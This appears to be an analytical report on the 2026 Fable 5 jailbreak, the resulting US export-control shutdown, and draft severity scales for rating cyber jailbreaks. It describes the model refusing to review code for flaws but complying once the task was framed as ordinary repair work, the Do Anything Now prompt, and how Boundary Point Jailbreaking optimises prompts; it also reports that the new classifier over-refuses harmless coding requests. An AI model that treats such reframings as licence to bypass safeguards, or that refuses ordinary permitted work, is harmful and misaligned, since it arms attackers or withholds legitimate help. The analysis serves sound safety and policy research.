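Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. Since April, Anthropic had offered its Mythos models only to a vetted group of companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before criminals had similar tools. The government approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export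 controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then tested the public version. The most detailed public description of their unpublished report is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, from the security firm Luta Security. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm, wrote it after reading the report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented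 the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

Such a script can be useful to an attacker. A maintainer checks a patch by giving the program an input that triggers the flaw and confirming that the patched version no longer fails. An attacker can use that input, called a proof of concept, as the starting point for an exploit. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, adds that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to search for flaws.

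### The directive of June 12

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

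On Friday, June 12, the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to do so because of a "national security threat", and that the caller gave no further details. An official described hours of unsuccessful talks that began early that day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it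 disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The legal power was not new, but Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The return of service

Talks began almost at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By the next day the two sides had reached an impasse. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

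Fable returned with a new safeguard classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure suggests she was too pessimistic about a fix, but the extra refusals support her prediction about defenders.

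DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. The government did not explain how much the classifier or these promises had influenced its decision, so it is unclear from the withdrawal whether officials had come to see the original jailbreak as minor or considered it fixed.

### What did the jailbreak unlock?

The main factual disagreement was over whether the jailbreak gave users anything they couldn't get from other models. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that none it had seen provided any "Mythos-specific uplift".

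Anthropic's best evidence is its own comparison, in which weaker models matched Fable's results. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that US export controls can't restrict, so an intruder could have got the same help from it.

Anthropic's first statement understated the finding. It mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", whereas Moussouris also describes planted ones. It also left out the exploit demonstration, which Anthropic disclosed on June 30. Finding a planted flaw is better evidence of skill because it can't have been in the model's training data. But weaker models found the same flaws, so the omitted details don't make the jailbreak much more serious.

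Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also disputed the officials' account. He told Axios that the government was alarmed about proofs of concept, which only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn into fully autonomous attacks (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). He said Fable could not find all the security bugs in the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that Amazon was not claiming it could.

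By June 16, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter that Stamos organised against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of what the researchers found, though it is good evidence of how much defenders value these tools.

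The government published much less. Its case rested on a report from what it called a "highly credible trusted partner". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes the phrase. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, but S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from a CAISI assessment.

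It is also unclear how many jailbreaks the government knew about. Anthropic understood that officials had received one, while CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. If another company reported a worse jailbreak, Anthropic's comparison did not cover it.

Even for the Amazon technique, the comparison doesn't show how much the jailbreak unlocks. Suppose a jailbroken Fable finds ten flaws that Haiku, a much weaker model, can also find. The technique may unlock only easy work, or it may unlock everything and the researchers happened to try it on easy work. To tell which, a tester could add ten flaws that Mythos 5 finds and every other available model misses. If the jailbroken Fable found none of them, that would support Anthropic's account, while finding nine would mean the officials were largely right. Anthropic's June 30 post doesn't report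 such a test.

Anthropic's claim about what the researchers demonstrated is therefore well supported, though mostly by the company's own tests. Officials published no evidence for their much larger claim, but a demonstration on simple flaws can't rule it out.

### How much would justify a shutdown?

The two sides also disagreed about how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer has to withdraw a model. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that the Fable 5 jailbreak bypassed the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he thought it was hard to describe a bypass as not serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

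This argument partly assumes the disputed fact, because a user who gets past one safeguard doesn't necessarily gain access to all of the model's cyber capabilities. A more cautious version avoids this assumption. On June 12 nobody outside Anthropic could be sure how far the technique reached, and it might have been reasonable to take the model offline for a few days to find out. That would justify a short pause for testing better than a shutdown of nearly three weeks.

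Stamos gave much more weight to the harm a shutdown would do. Defenders were racing to repair flaws before attackers could use them, and the controls took away the defenders' best tools while Chinese models remained available. Anthropic objected to the precedent. It said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, developers could hardly release any new frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness.

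GPT-5.5 is a useful test of Anthropic's argument. CNAS notes that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, yet the model was still widely available in June. OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreak by then. An administration official gave Axios another reason for treating the models differently, saying that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

That standard is coherent, but it makes the severity of a jailbreak almost irrelevant, because the model's ability decides the outcome. If any bypass of a Mythos-level model is unacceptable and no safeguard is perfect, no developer can offer such a model to the public. The government did not keep to that standard, since it let Fable return with safeguards that Anthropic still considered imperfect.

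Some officials were also judging Anthropic's conduct. One source told Axios the government would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused a fix and had received no details in the initial call. The accounts conflict, but 90 minutes was almost certainly too short to train and test a new classifier, so in practice the demand was to take the model down.

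Better evidence would not have settled the whole dispute. Two officials could agree on a 5% chance that the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities and still disagree about a shutdown if one feared an attack on banks and the other feared leaving defenders without the model.

### What a shared scale could have settled

A scale that both sides had accepted before June would have helped most with the factual questions, provided it also specified how to test a reported jailbreak.

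| Question | Type | What a shared scale could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Could other available models produce the same results? | Fact | Settle it, by requiring the same tasks on an agreed set of models |
| Did the technique open abilities that only Mythos 5 had? | Fact | Largely settle it, by requiring tests on harder flaws |
| Is a bypass serious if it adds nothing to existing tools? | Standard | Settle what to call it |
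| How much unlocking justifies a shutdown? | Standard | Leave it open, unless both sides had also agreed on a response to each severity level |
| Had a China-linked group gained access to Mythos? | Fact | Nothing |

Sacks and Stamos could have used such a scale to find where they disagreed. Anthropic's later draft, for example, gives its lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools. If Sacks had accepted that rating, he would have had to argue for a shutdown on other grounds, such as Anthropic's response or the danger of the underlying model.

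Officials also had other grounds. One unnamed person said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was not open to the public. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the models' "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled product reaches the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A low rating for the Amazon jailbreak would not have addressed these concerns about access.

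The rating would also have had to come faster than the two-week review, and from someone both sides trusted. Anthropic brought in Moussouris, who told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. The administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", according to an unnamed Axios source quoted by Kahn. CNAS recommended a standing government process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models from different developers and grade them along four axes. It acknowledged that this process would inform the government's decisions without making them.

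On June 18, with both models still offline, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were negotiating a deal that included a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it had begun drafting a severity framework with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute.

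## The two draft scales for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic outlined its jailbreak scale on June 30, 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5, and published a fuller draft in early July. The Frontier Model Forum released a draft for the whole industry in November. On both scales, a reviewer gives a jailbreak four scores and combines them into one severity level.

Both drafts borrow the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 so that vendors, security teams and regulators can compare them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points to an earlier attempt to do this for AI, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a group that sets out good practice in software security. That system was at version 0.8 in mid-2026, and its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It covers many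 problems besides jailbreaks, such as tampering with a model's training data, while the two newer drafts cover only jailbreaks that get past cyber safeguards.

### How Anthropic scores a jailbreak

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, but Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", so the ratio isn't exact. If the ratio were three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

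The level depends on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker. Discoverability and ease of weaponization describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
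| Breadth | How many different targets or attack types the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

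Anthropic calls uplift "capability gain" and scores it from 0 to 4. The other three axes reportedly run from 0 to 2, so the maximum total would be 10, with capability gain making up 40% of it.

The reviewer works through the scale in this order:

1. Score capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes.
3. Add the four scores.
4. Convert the total into a provisional level.
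5. Decide whether there is a reason to raise that level. Nobody may lower it.

Two of Anthropic's examples mark the ends of the scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt is CJS-4 if it disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. A jailbreak that produces a textbook SQL injection, which involves typing database code into a website's search box, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

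The quality of the model's output affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws in the image library from the earlier example, and only two are real. An intruder who can't tell which two would still have to hire an expert to check the list. Anthropic would give this jailbreak a lower score than one that produced only the two real flaws.

Anthropic also separates two kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns knowledge of security, and ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak might take a prompting specialist a week to operate but produce an exploit that few human experts could write. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The scores would be reversed for a one-line prompt that helps a beginner slightly with a password attack.

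Breadth depends on what a jailbreak can be reused for. A jailbreak that exposes only one flaw in one image library scores zero on this axis, even if the flaw is serious. One that also works for other kinds of flaws lets an intruder attack many hospitals. It is also more likely to help with every step of an attack, which matters when the intruder must complete them all to do harm.

### When reviewers may raise the level

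Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise a provisional level. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may be unable to block the technique soon because it exploits something fundamental about the model. Or the technique may be much more dangerous when combined with another open jailbreak.

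That last reason could apply, for instance, if one jailbreak gets a model to find flaws but not to write exploits, and another does the reverse. Each might deserve a modest level alone, but an intruder with both could go from source code to a working attack.

The draft is less clear about a jailbreak with no capability gain. Such a jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops, but the draft also allows provisional levels to be raised and states no exception for CJS-0. A reviewer might therefore argue that a technique that adds nothing by itself should still get a higher level because it completes another technique. If Anthropic wants the CJS-0 rating to be final, it should state this in the next version.

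The ban on lowering a level also prevents a company that rates a jailbreak of its own product from reducing the result because it looks too alarming. The company can still choose low scores on the individual axes, though, and capability gain, the most important axis, requires the most judgement.

### The Log4Shell examples

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free library that many programs use to record what they do. An attacker could take over a server by sending it a line of text that Log4j would record.

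Anthropic imagines a model that someone has jailbroken into finding the Log4Shell flaw. It sets two of its three cases in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The third is set today, when every scanner detects it. Capability gain is therefore high in the 2021 cases and zero in the present-day one, which is graded CJS-0, even though the model does essentially the same thing each time.

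The following table applies the rubric to two possible versions of the 2021 case and to the present-day case. The points are illustrative, not Anthropic's own scores.

| Case | Capability gain (0–4) | Breadth (0–2) | Ease of weaponization (0–2) | Discoverability (0–2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021: the technique finds only this flaw, takes weeks of skilled prompting, and is known to one trusted reporter | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
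| December 2021: the technique works for many kinds of attack, takes one prompt, and is posted online | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Today: the technique finds only Log4Shell | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 0 |

Both 2021 versions get the maximum score for capability gain, because finding such a flaw would have been expert-level work with severe consequences. The public, general technique gets the maximum total, which would make it CJS-4. It closely resembles the publicly shared prompt in Anthropic's CJS-4 example.

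The narrow, secret technique gets only 4 points out of 10. But a reviewer would have a strong case for raising its level, because Anthropic gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so. Someone who had found Log4Shell before anyone else could have used it to attack a great many servers, even if they had found it with a jailbreak that was hard to repeat. The final level for a case like this therefore depends more on the reviewer's discretion than on the points total.

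In the present-day case, it doesn't matter whether the jailbreak is public and works with a single prompt, because an intruder who wants to find Log4Shell in a hospital's system can run an ordinary scanner.

The rating therefore has to include the date of the assessment. A reviewer who scored the jailbreak just before Log4Shell became public and one who scored it a year later could give different scores and both be right. Whether a scale's baseline should move over time is a separate dispute.

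### Scoring the Fable 5 finding twice

The same method can be applied to the jailbreak that led to the June export controls. Anthropic and the government disagreed about what it unlocked, so the table includes a separate score for each side's account. These points are also illustrative.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (0–4) | 0: weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same exploit demonstration | 4: the technique unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 |
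| Breadth (0–2) | Not scored | 2: those abilities cover many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization (0–2) | Not scored | 1: the request was simple, but the researchers did several steps by hand |
| Discoverability (0–2) | Not scored | 0 to 2, depending on the date and the reading of the rule |
| Total | 0 | 7 to 9 |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably High or Critical |

The two sides would have ended up at nearly opposite ends of the scale, starting from a disagreement over whether other models could already do what the technique made possible. If they could, the scoring stops there, but if only Mythos 5 had those abilities, almost all the rest of the score follows from that fact.

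Anthropic's zero is easy to defend for the results the Amazon researchers obtained. A reviewer might still give one point if the jailbroken Fable did the work much faster than the weaker models, because Mitchell reports that a technique can also count if it materially reduces the time, expertise or resources an attacker needs. The other axes would then add one point each for breadth and ease of weaponization and up to two for discoverability, raising the total from 0 to between 3 and 5.

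The government's four points depend on a claim for which officials published no evidence. The researchers' manual work in turning Fable's output into test scripts might also lower that score. If that work required security knowledge, the model replaced less of an expert's work, and the deduction belongs under capability gain. If it required only patience with prompts, the deduction belongs under ease of weaponization. Under the draft, two reviewers could therefore deduct the point in different places, or deduct it twice.

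Discoverability is the hardest axis to score in this case. On June 12 the technique was in an unpublished report. Under Anthropic's rule, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, but one so easy to find that it might as well be public gets full marks. On June 16 the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted Moussouris as confirming that the researchers had asked the models to "fix this code", and many programmers type something like that every day.

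After June 16 anyone could read about the request, so there was no longer a case for a score of zero. The score could therefore have risen by two points in four days, although neither the model nor the technique had changed. On the government's account, that might have been enough to move the jailbreak up a level.

A reviewer could also have considered raising the level on June 12 because Anthropic had no fix ready. That reason was much weaker by the end of the month. Resilient Cyber reports that the Commerce Department's CAISI independently verified Anthropic's figure for how often the new classifier blocks the technique.

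### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum's draft has the same basic design. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, version 1.0 has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. They fall into two categories: severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use).

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
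|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated categories of attack, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model with further instructions | A novice can complete an automated cyber task with little effort |
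| Ease of discovery | Very large spending on tokens, privileged access, or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up and use it |

The final rating, from low to critical, comes from adding the scores for the two categories. Capability gain contributes at most a quarter of the 12 possible points, compared with 40% in Anthropic's draft. But the Forum considers it the most important component and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling.

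Suppose a one-line prompt is widely available online, works for many kinds of attack and needs no skill, but produces results only slightly better than those of existing tools. It might score 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three criteria, for a total of 10 out of 12. Another technique might be very expensive to discover, need an expert to operate and work on only one kind of target. If it scored 3 for capability gain and 0 on the other criteria, its total would be 3.

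If the scores are only added together, the widely available prompt looks far more serious than the expensive technique. A ceiling based on capability gain would limit the prompt's rating because the prompt adds so little to what attackers already have. A floor would keep the expensive technique from getting a trivial rating because the technique unlocks nearly everything the model can do to that target. How much these limits change the final ratings depends on where the Forum sets them, and this effect is one of the most useful things for outsiders to test during the comment period.

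Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model carry out a DDoS attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. An attacker can already buy that service on the black market or use a model with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak provides no capability gain. The score would be higher if the jailbroken model could produce a more effective attack than the ones for sale.

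Denial of service is also on Anthropic's list of prohibited uses. A jailbreak can therefore unlock a request in the most dangerous category and still score zero for capability gain.

A zero on the Forum's scale means that ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies and the security industry's standard ratings, should deal with the jailbreak. The Forum stresses that it doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless or that the developer can ignore it. Anthropic's label for its lowest level, "Informational", could more easily lead readers to think that nobody needs to act.

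### An unclear point in the Forum's definitions

The Forum's scale for capability gain uses different baselines at its two ends. It defines a score of 0 by comparing the jailbroken model with other available tools, and a score of 3 by comparing it with the same model without safeguards.

These definitions are consistent for the strongest model on the market, since removing all its safeguards gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere and a partial bypass gives them less. They can conflict for weaker models. If somebody completely jailbreaks a two-year-old model that is weaker than several free ones, the jailbreak fits the description of a 3 because the model performs as well as it would without safeguards, but it also fits the description of a 0 because the model offers nothing beyond existing tools.

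The Forum almost certainly intends a score of zero here, since its scale disregards jailbreaks that add nothing to what is available elsewhere. Anthropic's draft avoids the problem by defining its top score in terms of the help an expert gets. The Forum could fix its definition by adding that a 3 requires abilities well beyond those of other available tools.

News coverage has described this component in different ways. Kumari, in *Explained*, summarises it as the "new or restricted capability" that a jailbreak unlocks. Readers relying on this summary might count any restricted ability as a gain, including the DDoS attack that anyone can buy.

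### The Fable 5 finding on the Forum's scale

Using the Forum's definitions, readers could easily have seen where the officials and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5. The officials' claim nearly matches the Forum's description of a 3, since Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's account matches the description of a 0.

If the government was right, capability scope would also be 3, because Mythos could both find flaws and carry out other kinds of attack. Ease of deployment might be 1, given the manual steps. Ease of discovery would perhaps start at 2, since the researchers needed no privileged access or unusual equipment to think of the request. The total would be 9 out of 12, rising to 10 once the request was public.

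As reported, the Forum's description of ease of discovery is based on the resources or access an attacker needs. It doesn't automatically give a technique a zero when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is probably the better approach for a technique as simple as "fix this code", because an intruder could think of it without seeing Amazon's report. But confidentiality does protect the public when a technique is complicated and took months to develop, and Anthropic's rule takes that into account.

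If Anthropic's account is right, the ceiling would keep the rating at the bottom of the scale regardless of the other components. Under either draft, the answer would therefore depend on testing the technique on harder flaws.

### The Center's four axes

The third proposal, by Ben Hayum, is part of the government process that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended on June 26. Hayum suggested judging each jailbreak by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. CNAS did not assign points to these axes.

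Universality measures whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields. Hayum's example of a universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", a text that early users of ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer, whether about cyberattacks, biological weapons or sexual content. The drafts from Anthropic and the Forum would count only the help such a text gave with cyberattacks.

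Depth is how long a jailbreak keeps working during an interaction. The shallowest jailbreaks work for a single question and answer, deeper ones for a whole conversation, and the deepest while a model works on its own through a long task. According to the Fable 5 documentation, which CNAS cites, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long, tool-using tasks within days.

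Neither of the other proposals has a separate axis for depth, which would have been useful in June. Much of the danger of Mythos 5 came from its ability to work through an attack without help. If the Amazon technique worked only in short exchanges that a person had to piece together, it could not have unlocked that ability. On Anthropic's scale, a reviewer has to record depth partly under capability gain and partly under ease of weaponization.

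"Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting content is, from minor or already available material to abilities that could cause severe harm and are otherwise out of reach. It is close to capability gain but puts more weight on the harm itself.

Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Hayum distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a finished prompt. "Do Anything Now" was a finished prompt that anyone could copy. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026, is a technique for making new prompts.

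An attacker who tries to jailbreak a well-protected model usually learns nothing from a refusal, because a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. Boundary Point Jailbreaking gets around this by randomly distorting a large batch of harmful requests until some get through. The attacker then keeps adjusting a piece of text added to the requests to raise the share that gets through, while gradually removing the distortions, and ends up with a text that works on the original requests.

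Someone who reads about this method still has to build the software and run the search, so it spreads more slowly than a prompt. But it can produce many prompts, including ones for models that didn't exist when AISI published it. A scale that rates one jailbreak at a time can easily leave this out. The Forum's scale would score each finished prompt separately for ease of discovery, even though the same method could make many of them easier to find at once.

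### Comparing the three proposals

The proposals overlap a good deal, although they use different names for the same things.

| | Anthropic's CJS | Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 | Center for a New American Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 |
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, 0–4 | Capability gain, 0–3 | Unlocks |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth, within cyber | Capability scope, within cyber | Universality, including other fields |
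| How long an interaction it survives | No separate axis | No separate component | Depth |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| How the scores combine | Sum, with a stop at zero capability gain; reviewers may raise the level | Sum, with capability gain as floor and ceiling | No formula |
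| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | An assessment that guides the government's response |
| Main users | Developers and governments | Developers and security researchers | US government |

The Center is the most explicit about what should follow from an assessment. Its options include patching the individual jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, restricting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. It adds that the government can help likely targets protect themselves. If a jailbreak made it easier to attack hospitals, for example, officials could help them install patches while the developer worked on a fix.

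A government choosing among such responses needs to know about depth and about dangers outside cybersecurity. A single level is more practical for a team that fixes jailbreaks and has to sort a long queue of reports. Kumari describes the Forum's scores as a way to rank jailbreaks so that organisations can fix the most serious first.

### Who wrote the drafts and what changed

Anthropic drafted CJS with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and also used feedback from the government. It asked academics, companies, civil society groups and officials to criticise the draft. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

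All four companies also belong to the Forum, whose other members in mid-2026 were OpenAI and Meta. Tom's Hardware found the two drafts "strikingly similar" and thought Anthropic might have helped with the second, but had no confirmation. The shared membership makes some influence likely, but it is less clear how much OpenAI and Meta contributed or whether they pushed for any of the changes.

The clearest changes between July and November are in the scoring. Capability gain went from the axis with the widest range to one of four components with equal ranges, but it also became a formal limit on the rating. Anthropic's rule limits the rating only when capability gain is zero. The Forum's ceiling can also limit the rating of a jailbreak that adds a little capability, so a disagreement between a 0 and a 1 should matter less than it would under CJS.

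The Forum also labeled one pair of axes in Anthropic's draft severity and the other likelihood. Separating the two could help a developer choose a response. A severe but unlikely jailbreak may call for a careful investigation, while a mild, widely known one may need only a routine classifier update.

The move from one company to an industry body also makes reports about different products easier to compare. If a researcher finds that the same technique works on Claude and GPT, both developers could rate it with the same definitions. Their ratings might still reasonably differ, because the technique might unlock much more in one model than in the other.

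Neither draft is finished. Anthropic described its July text as an early draft. The Forum calls version 1.0 an initial release and intends to test it on different jailbreaks. It is accepting comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Why neither scale grades a model

A severity level belongs to one technique, used on one model at a particular time. A model with excellent hacking skills and no known jailbreak has a tier but no severity level. The jailbreak framework contains no capability thresholds, but the Frontier Model Forum also has a cyber programme that works towards common ones, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*.

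The model's ability affects the rating indirectly, because a jailbreak can't unlock skills that the model lacks. The same prompt might be CJS-0 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and CJS-4 on Fable 5. A higher score for Fable would be evidence that it is the more capable model, but a low score would be poor evidence about its ability, because the technique might have been weak.

Grades for models and grades for jailbreaks are easy to confuse because they use the same words. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" for models, Anthropic uses them for jailbreaks, and the Forum's ratings also go up to critical. Approved customers can use the cyber functions of GPT-6 Cyber, a model in OpenAI's Critical tier, without a jailbreak. If one of them misused the model, the harm could be severe, but neither jailbreak scale would apply because there would be no jailbreak to rate.

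## Whether the severity scores are sound

A single severity level is useful for comparing jailbreaks only if it makes sense to add the four scores together and different reviewers would give similar scores. Both drafts also assume that a jailbreak doesn't matter when attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

### Adding ranks

The scores on each axis are ranks, so they show the order of the levels but not how far apart they are. On Anthropic's scale, a capability gain of 2 is greater than a gain of 1, but not necessarily twice as great.

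Suppose Anthropic receives reports of two jailbreaks. The first makes the model find a single obscure flaw in the image library that only a top expert could have found otherwise. Repeating this jailbreak takes weeks of skilled prompting, and the researcher who developed it has told only Anthropic. The second gives slightly better help than free tools do with a few kinds of attack. It takes some skill to use and some effort to find.

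| Axis | Narrow, secret, expert-level jailbreak | Modest all-round jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (0–4) | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth (0–2) | 0 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization (0–2) | 0 | 1 |
| Discoverability (0–2) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Equal totals get the same provisional level under any rule that converts totals into levels, yet few security teams would consider these two equally serious.

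Anthropic could reply that its scale is roughly logarithmic. If harm is the product of several factors, such as how much help an attacker gets and how many targets the help works on, then adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the factors. One way to write this is:

H = k × g^G × r^(B + W + D)

Here H is the harm, k is a constant, and G, B, W and D are the scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Each point of capability gain multiplies the harm by g, and each point on any other axis multiplies it by r. This reading also explains why scoring stops when capability gain is zero, since zero help multiplied by any number of targets is still zero.

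But adding the points gives the right order only if g and r are equal. The table shows the harm from the two jailbreaks under three assumptions, with k set to 1.

| Factor per point of capability gain (g) | Factor per point elsewhere (r) | Narrow jailbreak | Modest jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 81 | 81 |
| 5 | 2 | 625 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 128 |

In the second row, the narrow jailbreak is about 16 times as harmful as the modest one, and in the third it is an eighth as harmful. Anthropic offers no evidence for any particular factors. The wider range for capability gain doesn't help either, because it raises the maximum without making each point worth more.

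Reviewers can partly fix this by raising the level when an output is severe, even if the technique is "narrow or unreliable". But the draft doesn't specify how far to raise it, so one reviewer might go up one level and another might go straight to Critical. The draft also doesn't let anyone lower a level, even if the modest jailbreak's total exaggerates the danger.

The Forum's floor and ceiling use ranks more soundly, because they depend only on which capability-gain score is higher. The narrow jailbreak would total 3 on the Forum's scale and the modest one 4, but the floor and ceiling could reverse that order.

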